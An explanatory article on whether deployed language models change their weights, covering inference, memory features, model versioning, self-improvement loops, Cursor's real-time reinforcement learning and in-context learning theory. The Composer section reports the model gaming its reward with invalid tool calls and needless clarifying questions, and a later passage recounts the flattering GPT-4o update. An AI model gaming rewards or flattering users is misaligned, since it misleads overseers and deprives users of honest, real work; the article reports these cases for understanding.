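# Whether deployed language models update their own weights, and who starts the loops that improve them

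## Weights, context and training runs

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its architecture fixes the order of its calculations, and its weights, billions of stored numbers, determine the results. Developers set the weights by training, save them as a checkpoint, and then run that checkpoint for the public. Running the model is called inference. A model normally does not learn while it is in use, even though training and inference share much of their arithmetic. Some products, however, retrain their models often, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edits its own weights.

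### One request

When someone types a short question into a chatbot, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the network. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this loop for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. An answer takes a few hundred rounds. The context, which grows by one token each round, is everything the model can read while it produces the next token: the operator's instructions, the earlier turns, the question and its own unfinished reply.

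Reprocessing the whole context for each new token would be wasteful, so the server processes the prompt once and keeps the intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. After that it processes only the newest token and looks up the rest. This cache is what grows during a conversation. For LLaMA 2-13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights, the cache takes up 6.7 gigabytes at a context of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 gigabytes for the weights.

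At each step, the chips load the weights chunk by chunk and discard each chunk after use, as *How To Scale Your Model* describes in its chapter on serving. The chips write nothing back to the stored copy. When the session ends, the server can reuse the cache's memory for another person's conversation, which runs on the same 13 billion weights.

### One training step

Training requires something that an ordinary chat doesn't supply, namely a measure of how wrong the output was. That measure is the loss. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, gives the procedure: compute the loss with the present weights, find the direction that would lower it, move the weights a little that way, repeat. Konkuk University's *Lab2-1. Linear Regression via Gradient Descent* has it as a formula:

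w_new = w − (learning rate × gradient)

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. It points in the direction that increases the loss, so the update has a minus sign to move the weight the other way. The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

Take a toy model with a single weight, which makes its prediction by multiplying the input by w. Let w be 3, and let the training example have an input of 2 and a correct answer of 10. The model predicts 6. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16, and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. At a learning rate of 0.05 the update is

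w_new = 3 − (0.05 × −16) = 3.8

The prediction rises to 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step brings w to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps move w gradually closer to 5, where the prediction is exactly right. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have moved w to 7.8 and raised the loss to 31.36. So the formula doesn't prevent an update from making a model worse.

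A real training run does this to billions of weights at once. In the main phase, the correct answer is the token that came next in some existing text, and the loss is low if the model gave that token a high probability. Later phases use other signals, such as people's ratings or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The formula works the same way however good or bad the signal is. If the toy example had listed 4 as the correct answer, the same formula would have moved w towards 2.

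Updating weights requires data that an inference server doesn't hold. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the memory for training a 13-billion-weight model at roughly 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 gigabytes for the optimiser state (running records kept for each weight during training) and 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Inference involves no gradients or optimiser state, so praising a model in a chat does not change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, makes the same point for lay readers.

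### What can change between two answers

A chatbot may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday. Chance alone can cause this, since the program draws its tokens at random. If chance is not the reason, something has changed in the context, the stored notes, the harness or the weights, and these causes are hard to tell apart from the outside.

The context is the most temporary of them. A correction in the third turn of a conversation affects the fourth because the model reads it in the context. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays there, and it doesn't carry over to other conversations.

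Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, starts every session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic, two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions. People write instructions, and the model writes notes based on a user's corrections and preferences. The program loads both at the start of each conversation. The model treats them like any other text in its context, so it may fail to follow them. Anthropic advises keeping an instruction file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. A note lasts until someone deletes or rewrites it, and may apply to one project, one user, or everybody in an organisation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* offers developers a variant in which the model looks up its files only when it needs them. People usually have this kind of stored text in mind when they say that a chatbot "remembers" them.

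The harness is the program around the model, with its standing instructions, tools, memory and settings. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes in the company's products, none of them to the weights:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. It went back on this on 7 April.
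- On 26 March it shipped code that was supposed to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing recur at every later turn. The model carried on with less and less record of why it had done what it had done, until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and the line came out on 20 April.

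Customers who used the same models directly through the programming interface were unaffected. A harness change affects every user of that product until somebody reverses it. Users saw real changes in behaviour over weeks, but they could not have determined from the behaviour alone that the weights had not changed.

A change to the weights lasts as long as the new checkpoint stays in service and affects everyone the company serves from it, whatever they typed, which is a good reason for caution. Transformer points out that bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its earlier training, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit a change to fewer users by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of a fixed model. Google lets business customers tune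 its Gemini models this way, and each customer's adapter affects only that customer's users.

### Six decisions behind a training run

Since the weights change only when some process computes a loss and applies an update, one can ask who set that process going. "A human did" is the usual answer, and it is too coarse to be of much use. At least six decisions lie between an idea for a better model and a better model in public use:

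1. choosing the goal, meaning what the new version should be better at;
2. building the scorer, the test, reward or judge that decides whether a change counts as better;
3. granting compute, which is to say paying for the chips and the time;
4. starting the run;
5. judging the result;
6. releasing the checkpoint to users.

Different parties can take the steps in an improvement loop. An engineer might choose a goal, write a test, reserve a budget and schedule a job to run each night. By the hundredth night, no person has started anything for months, but it would be odd to say that the machine initiated the loop. Here, a loop counts as human-initiated if a person decided on its goal, budget or start, even if the later steps run without human involvement.

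Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of these distinctions. In April 2026 the company reported giving a team of Claude agents (models that run in a loop with tools) the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the question of a release barely came up.

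The scorer deserves particular scrutiny because it can involve a human decision that is easy to overlook. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% of 45 self-improving systems check their progress against a closed target that a machine can mark, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective. The loop can run unattended once the target exists, but somebody had to choose that target. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for Der Spiegel, similarly quotes the computer scientist Zitong Yang as saying in June 2026 that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the AI is still poor at evaluating its own results. This is one specialist's assessment, and it may soon be out of date.

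### Recursive self-improvement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

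Such a loop is now called recursive self-improvement, but definitions vary. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with a definition that requires the improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just raise its scores on tasks. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that this had not yet happened.

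A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A fully autonomous pipeline might produce successors that write better emails but are no better at AI research, while a laboratory staffed by people might use each model to build the next one faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a mathematical model of the second case. It treats the AI models and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors as a single system, and examines how much of a gain in capability returns as research productivity, and after what delay. Such a loop can exist in a company where no model changes its own weights. Yudkowsky's definition is demanding in another way. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that in almost all cases "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop", because the procedure that produces the improvements is a fixed program.

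Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, have tried to bring order to this literature. They sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. One axis is what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | 393 | revising an answer, adjusting weights for one query, rewriting the harness or its notes |
| The model, through a training phase | 340 | training on data or rewards that the model generated |
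| The evaluator | 318 | better judges, tests and scoring rubrics |
| The research process | 139 | agents that propose and run experiments |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Most of the work in the top row leaves the weights alone, though Chen and colleagues' supplementary search also found 87 papers on test-time training, which does update weights during use. They note that a revised answer lasts only for the episode, a test-time update lasts for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. A bad weight update can be easier to undo than a corrupted procedure in a shared library, because a developer can roll back the update, while the procedure may already have spread to other agents.

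Chen and colleagues' second axis is how far the loop is closed, meaning who validates the improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal does the scoring while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. Almost everything in the collection is human-on-the-loop.

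It also falls almost entirely under what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and has no fixed external standard. Chen and colleagues find that improvement is strongest where the check is strongest. Proof checkers rank first, followed by running the code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. They present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

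The counts are imperfect because the sample of papers depends on the search terms, keyword rules did much of the sorting, and a single annotator made the corrections. A more serious problem is that the sample covers work inside leading AI companies only as far as they publish it, so the most advanced loops are the most likely to be missing.

A "closed" loop can still depend on people. The most closed example Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the post-training (the phase after a model's main training) of a 30-billion-weight model for four rounds over several weeks. With no person in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. People had still specified the objective and the space of changes to search, and presumably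 someone paid for the chips.

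## What deployed services do with their weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each document which model a customer gets under which name. In all three cases, the company changes the model by replacing it with another. A customer sees only the name, which can stay the same when the model changes.

### Model names and versions

Of the three, Anthropic makes the firmest promise. Its *Model IDs and versioning* says the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, the name a developer's program puts in each request. A changed model gets a new ID. Recent IDs such as claude-sonnet-4-6 carry no date, but Anthropic says it is a common misconception that they point to the newest version. Anthropic can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model without changing its ID, and says such a change is the most likely cause when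 a stable model starts to behave differently.

OpenAI offers snapshots, which let a developer lock in one version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists a single snapshot with a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Information about later events can reach the model only through its context, for instance from a web search. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for this model, so customers can't change its weights.

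Providers intentionally change which model other names point to. The name chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT users currently get, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, at intervals of six to nine weeks. Someone who used chat-latest throughout that period presumably used several different sets of weights.

Google makes a looser promise, that its stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" names switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Even a stable name can come to refer to a different model. After retiring Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so programs that still used the old name switched models without any change to their code.

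On 25 September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded two models released three days earlier. Results on visual tasks improved under the same two model names, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Customers would notice a fix like this even if it left the weights unchanged.

Some developers doubt that dated model snapshots stay fixed. In *Behavior of the llm based on an old prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person reports that a prompt worked well for more than a month and then stopped producing reliable tool use. Another accuses OpenAI of changing dated snapshots in production. They may be right, but changes in routing or sampling, or a chance run of bad answers, would look much the same to them.

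### Memory features

A chatbot can recall facts about its user without updating its weights, although such recall is the most persuasive everyday evidence that it learns. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentions liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account because the software can add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. The model then receives a line about Thai food along with the question. Without that line, the same weights would produce the sort of lunch suggestions anyone might get.

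The user sees a remark in March and an answer that reflects it in May, but not the text that the software inserted in between. The service as a whole has learned in the everyday sense, since past experience changes its later behaviour, but its weights have not changed.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic over time. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, in April 2024, mostly saved notes when users asked for them. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that composes a memory from a person's chat history. The 2026 version also revises old entries without being asked. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in the company's internal figures, factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025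 system to 82.8%, and adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Dreaming produces text, which ChatGPT supplies as context and summarises on a page that the user can read and correct.

Claude's memory is even more clearly text. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat, and the settings page lists them all. Users can edit a topic, and the change applies from the next conversation on. A separate feature searches old chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. An experimental feature also lets users export their Claude memory and move it to another company's assistant. This would be pointless if the memory were stored in Claude's weights, because the other assistant has different weights.

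Users can also delete facts remembered as text, though doing so is tedious. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that removing a remembered fact requires deleting the saved memory, the chat in which it first came up, and any copy in the memory summary, an uploaded file or a connected app. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### How conversations reach later models

Conversations do affect weights, but more slowly. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it unless they opt out. Business products and the API are exempt by default. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may allow the entire conversation to be used for training. On personal accounts with the training setting switched on, OpenAI may use remembered information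 as well as the chats.

Since 2025, Anthropic has let consumers choose whether it trains on their chats. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it keeps chats for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise. The change doesn't apply to commercial customers. *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that users can later switch the setting off, which keeps both new and stored chats out of future training runs. It doesn't withdraw them from a run that has already started or a model that has already been trained. Unlike a note about Thai food, a conversation used in training has no line that someone can delete, because it has become a tiny contribution to billions of numbers.

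Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the company uses saved activity to train its generative models. Human reviewers also read a subset of chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones, and Google uses these reviews to improve later responses. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years and does not train on temporary chats.

A correction that someone types today may therefore help train a later model, along with many other people's conversations, and that model will serve everyone. The user consents to this but makes none of the six decisions behind a training run, from choosing the goal to releasing the model.

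### Checking the file

The evidence so far consists of the companies' own statements. With an open-weight model, one whose developer lets people download the weights, anyone can check for themselves whether the weights have changed. They can use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string.

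1. Download the model and compute the hash of every file in its folder.
2. Start a conversation. Tell the model an invented fact, correct its mistakes, praise it.
3. Open a second conversation without restarting the program, and ask for the invented fact.
4. Close the program and compute the hashes again.

With ordinary inference software and no memory feature, the fact from the first conversation is unavailable to the model in the second, and the hashes match. Running a single step of fine-tuning and saving the result changes the hash, unless the gradient is zero everywhere.

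The third step is needed because the hash covers only the files on the disk, and a program could in principle change the copy of the weights in working memory without changing the files. If the model fails to state the fact, that is only weak evidence against such a change, since a small update might not be enough to teach it. A stricter test would copy the weights out of working memory before and after the conversation and compare the copies. Hashing the whole folder also matters, because an adapter would probably be stored in a separate file.

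Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can directly check whether the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude have changed. Publishing a hash of the weights wouldn't help much, since customers can't tell whether the server is running the hashed file. Outsiders can send the same prompts every day and look for a shift in the answers, but a shift would show only that something had changed, and that may well be the harness, as with the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code. There are still decent reasons to believe the companies when they say the weights stay fixed. Their inference servers aren't set up for training, and updating the weights in the middle of a chat would break the products of business customers who rely on fixed versions.

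### Composer's five-hour cycle

The closest thing to an exception is Composer, the AI model built into the code editor made by the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains the model on its users' reactions and can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes outputs more probable if they earned a high reward and less probable if they earned a low one.

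Coding models mostly learn in simulated environments, where the model gets a practice task and a computer to do it on. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but a user who gives instructions, changes their mind and rejects part of the result is much harder, so Cursor trains with real users instead.

A cycle begins in the editor, which records how users respond to the current checkpoint's output. Cursor's systems collect billions of tokens of these interactions and convert them into rewards, which the training process uses to update all the model's weights. The new checkpoint then goes through a set of tests to check for unexpected regressions. These include CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there is no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle can collect users' responses to it.

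The speed matters because an update works best on data from the same version of the model it changes. With older data, the training would partly correct behaviour that the current version no longer shows, and Jackson and colleagues expect that it would more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, and the method needs large batches to make progress.

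Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different live users. Edits by the model that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them itself without giving baselines, margins of error or the number of checkpoints it took to reach them. Unlike most benchmark results, though, they come from people doing their jobs.

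Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without improving its work. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. On tasks where Composer usually failed, valid attempts received negative rewards and became less likely with each update. Invalid calls received no penalty, so they became more likely, and Composer ended up making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

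In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Questions are often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never gave the model an incentive to return to editing, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

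Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In both of their examples, however, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and Cursor's staff had to fix it.

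People at Cursor still take most of the decisions:

| Decision | Who takes it for Composer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Cursor's staff |
| Scorer | Staff write the reward and rewrite it when the model games it; users supply the reactions |
| Compute | The company |
| Start of each run | Presumably a schedule or program that staff set up |
| Judging the result | Test suites that staff chose |
| Release | Cursor, if the tests turn up no serious regression |

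Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether a person approves each checkpoint. With several checkpoints a day, it would be easy to rely on the tests alone. Either way, the loop counts as human-initiated because people chose its goal and pay for it.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the next version of the model, describes other choices that staff made. They picked the base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing candidates on their own tests. During training they watched for odd behaviour and occasionally added a reward to counter it, for example when the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments. The machines that generate practice answers during training can also take in new weights halfway through an answer, so that its later words come from a more recent version of the model than its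 earlier ones. This happens only in training, and a separate process computes the new weights, but it shows that a model's weights don't have to stay fixed while it produces text.

A conversation with Composer, like one with ChatGPT, does not itself change the model's weights, but Composer can be retrained on users' feedback sooner. Someone who rejects an edit in the morning might by evening be using a checkpoint that Cursor trained partly on that rejection, along with everyone else's. Cursor also wrote that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. The provider documents named here describe no product that goes further and updates weights for each user, though some newer or smaller service could already have one.

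### Why providers freeze the weights

The big chatbots don't have five-hour updates. Even if such updates work, one worry is what users would teach the model. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay has been the standard warning ever since, but it is a less exact precedent than people tend to assume, because it is unclear how much of what went wrong involved a change to the model's weights. Some of the worst posts were plain repetition, since Tay would repeat a sentence on request, and Microsoft published little about how the rest came about.

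The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a more relevant example, and it involved no attack. OpenAI released a new version of what was then ChatGPT's main model, and it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it after about three days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and that together the changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Tests before release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. People like agreement, so a reward based on their approval will favour it. This is some evidence against the view that real users keep a model honest, at least outside programming, where users have a reason to complain if the code doesn't run.

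OpenAI could undo the update because it still had the previous checkpoint. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A model that changed with every conversation would have no such obvious version to restore. It might also lose what it learned in earlier training, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that the safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for it.

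The other reason is that giving each user a personal copy of the weights would make serving slower and take more memory. A server handles many conversations at once, in a batch, and loads the shared weights only once per step for all of them. The 13-billion-weight model from before has 26 gigabytes of weights. For a batch of 32 short conversations, the chips read 26 gigabytes per step if the users share the weights, and 832 gigabytes if each user has a personal copy. On hardware that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, that takes about 9 milliseconds per token with shared weights and 277 milliseconds with personal copies, assuming all the copies fit into memory. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 would need roughly a terabyte per user at one byte per weight.

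Adapters avoid most of this. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices, and one of them might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. Instead of changing that matrix, W, an adapter adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W_new = W + B × A

B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but together they contain only 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W. In exchange, the correction is limited to 16 independent directions, a number called the adapter's rank. The server can use one shared copy of W to compute its part of the result for the whole batch, then add each user's correction. At the same ratio, a model with 26 gigabytes of weights would need about 100 megabytes per user.

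At that size, storage would hardly stop a large company from giving every customer a personal adapter. It is less certain what the adapter could learn. Transformer reports that adapters work for small updates but can't handle larger changes of skill. A single user also generates very little data to learn from. Cursor draws on billions of tokens per cycle and still finds the signal noisy, while one programmer might reject only a few dozen edits a day. A firm with thousands of programmers would generate more data, which may be why Cursor writes of tailoring Composer to organisations and not to individuals.

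## How a model adapts within a conversation while its weights stay fixed

A language model given a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task will often get the next one right, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. They broadly agree that it happens but disagree about how a network with fixed weights uses the examples, and in particular whether the process amounts to a kind of training.

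### Examples in the prompt

The effect became famous with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each prompt contained solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved case. For example, a prompt might list English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated English word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, without any gradient updates or fine-tuning. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy also rose faster with model size than accuracy without examples.

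*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes the examples in the prompt as temporary training data. As the network works through the prompt, only its hidden states, or intermediate results, change.

### Attention as a gradient step

One explanation is that the network trains a small model inside its own calculations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) works this out for a simple case.

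An attention layer turns each token into three vectors (lists of numbers) called the key, the value and the query. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every earlier token to get match scores, then adds up the values in proportion to those scores. Before this sum, standard attention applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues analysed linear attention, which leaves softmax out.

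Suppose a prompt contains two solved examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the task is to find what goes with 3. Someone could answer by training a model that multiplies its input by a single weight w, starting from w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is the average of (prediction − answer) × input, which is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 2 = −5. With a learning rate of 0.4, one step moves w to 2, and the model predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

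A linear attention layer can get the same 6 without any w. Let the inputs be the keys, the answers the values, and the 3 the query. The match scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying it by 0.2, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 6. In symbols, with η for the learning rate, N for the number of examples and x for the new input:

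prediction = (η / N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Training and attention add up the same products in a different order. Training first multiplies each answer by its input and brings in the new input last, while attention starts by comparing the new input with each earlier one. If the small model's weights don't start at zero, the values in attention have to be the model's errors instead of the answers. Von Oswald and colleagues also give attention weights that produce these values.

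They also checked whether training finds such weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression problems, each of which required fitting a linear rule to ten examples. The trained layer's predictions were almost exactly those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up gradient descent.

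The result depends on three assumptions: the layer has no softmax, each token contains both an input and its answer, and the network was trained only on regression problems. Later experiments in the same paper relax the second assumption by showing that early layers can learn to pair inputs with answers. Still, von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

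### Whether real language models do this

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the theory shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but not that training on ordinary text produces them.

Some of their evidence concerns the weights themselves. At the size of LLaMA, an open-weight Meta model, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices have a far smaller share of zeros. The multiplier in the formula (0.2 in the example) also depends on the number of examples, and the theory doesn't explain how a network would adjust it. In GPT-J, another open model, the ability to learn from examples held steady over a stretch of training while the weights kept changing, which is odd if the ability needs one special setting of the weights.

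Shen and colleagues' neatest argument is that the order of examples affects a language model's output but not a gradient step on a batch, which simply adds up the examples' contributions. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples. This was true even when the copies were fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that take examples one at a time and can therefore depend on their order.

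They also compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

This is strong evidence against the claim that prompting and fine-tuning are the same algorithm, but weaker evidence against the milder idea that some part of the network does something like a gradient step. Shen and colleagues couldn't search every part, so they tried a few plausible ones, such as the value matrix of a single layer. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, so to some extent they were comparing prompting with an overfitted model. The fine-tuned model scored only 42% on the news task, compared with 69% when it had 512 examples.

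A recent finding that prompting and fine-tuning produce similar outputs tells us little about whether they work by the same mechanism. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on six tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. With 16 examples in the prompt, it averaged 89.3% accuracy. Four kinds of gradient-based training on the same examples reached 86.5% to 88.2%. The trained models gave the same output as the prompted one on 81% to 83% of test items, but two methods this accurate would agree on roughly 79% even if their errors were unrelated.

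Theorists have moved beyond linear regression. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers classification by multi-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, look at prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They show that attention can weight the answers by score much as a basic reinforcement learning algorithm does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In their experiments with several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores.

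There are also rival descriptions of in-context learning. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that it behaves like gradient descent and also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by looking up the most similar examples. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the formula above gives more weight to inputs that match the new one. The same paper cites evidence that transformers use faster optimisation methods than gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, still treats the mechanism as an open question, which seems right for language models trained on ordinary text.

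### Context as an equivalent change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, instead ask what change to the weights would have had the same effect as the context. Their approach needs no assumptions about how the network was trained.

In a transformer, each attention layer passes its result to a small network called an MLP, which begins by multiplying that result by a weight matrix W. Let a be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the context, and a + d the vector it produces with the context. So d is what the context contributes. (The full theorem also deals with the connections that carry information around a layer, which are left out here.) With the context present, the MLP computes

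W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Now look for a matrix M that gives the same result from a alone, so that (W + M)a = Wa + Wd. This requires Ma = Wd, and one solution is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here (Wd)aᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every entry of Wd by every entry of a, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of a's entries. M is a solution because multiplying it by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa) / |a|², which equals Wd since aᵀa equals |a|². The formula works whenever a isn't zero. M has rank one, compared with 16 for the adapter in the previous section.

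Take a matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1).

- **With the context.** The vector is a + d = (1, 1), and W turns it into (2 + 1, 0 + 3) = (3, 3).
- **With changed weights.** Wd is (1, 3), and |a|² is 1, so M has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). W + M has the rows (3, 1) and (3, 3), which turn a = (1, 0) into (3, 3).

Any M whose first column is (1, 3) would have worked. The formula gives the one with the smallest entries overall, and Dherin and colleagues prove that this minimum is unique.

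The computer does only the first calculation. It never computes M, and the rows of W stay (2, 1) and (0, 3) before, during and after the prompt. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never performs the second calculation.

The equivalent update also depends on the token. Suppose the next token has a = (0, 1) and the context again contributes d = (0, 1). The correct result is W(0, 2) = (2, 6), but the earlier M gives (W + M)(0, 1) = (1, 3), the same as W gives with no context. This token needs a different M, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). So the prompt corresponds to a new imaginary weight change at every token, and in general no single change can replace the prompt exactly.

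Dherin and colleagues confirmed the algebra in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, where supplying the context and making the equivalent weight update gave results that agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the more complicated layers of Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to every position in the text, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

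The theorem explains less about learning than the title *Learning without training* might suggest. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training. Such a network has an M for every token, just as a trained one does, but it learns nothing useful from examples. A trained model is good at the task because training has made d helpful, and the theorem doesn't show how that happens.

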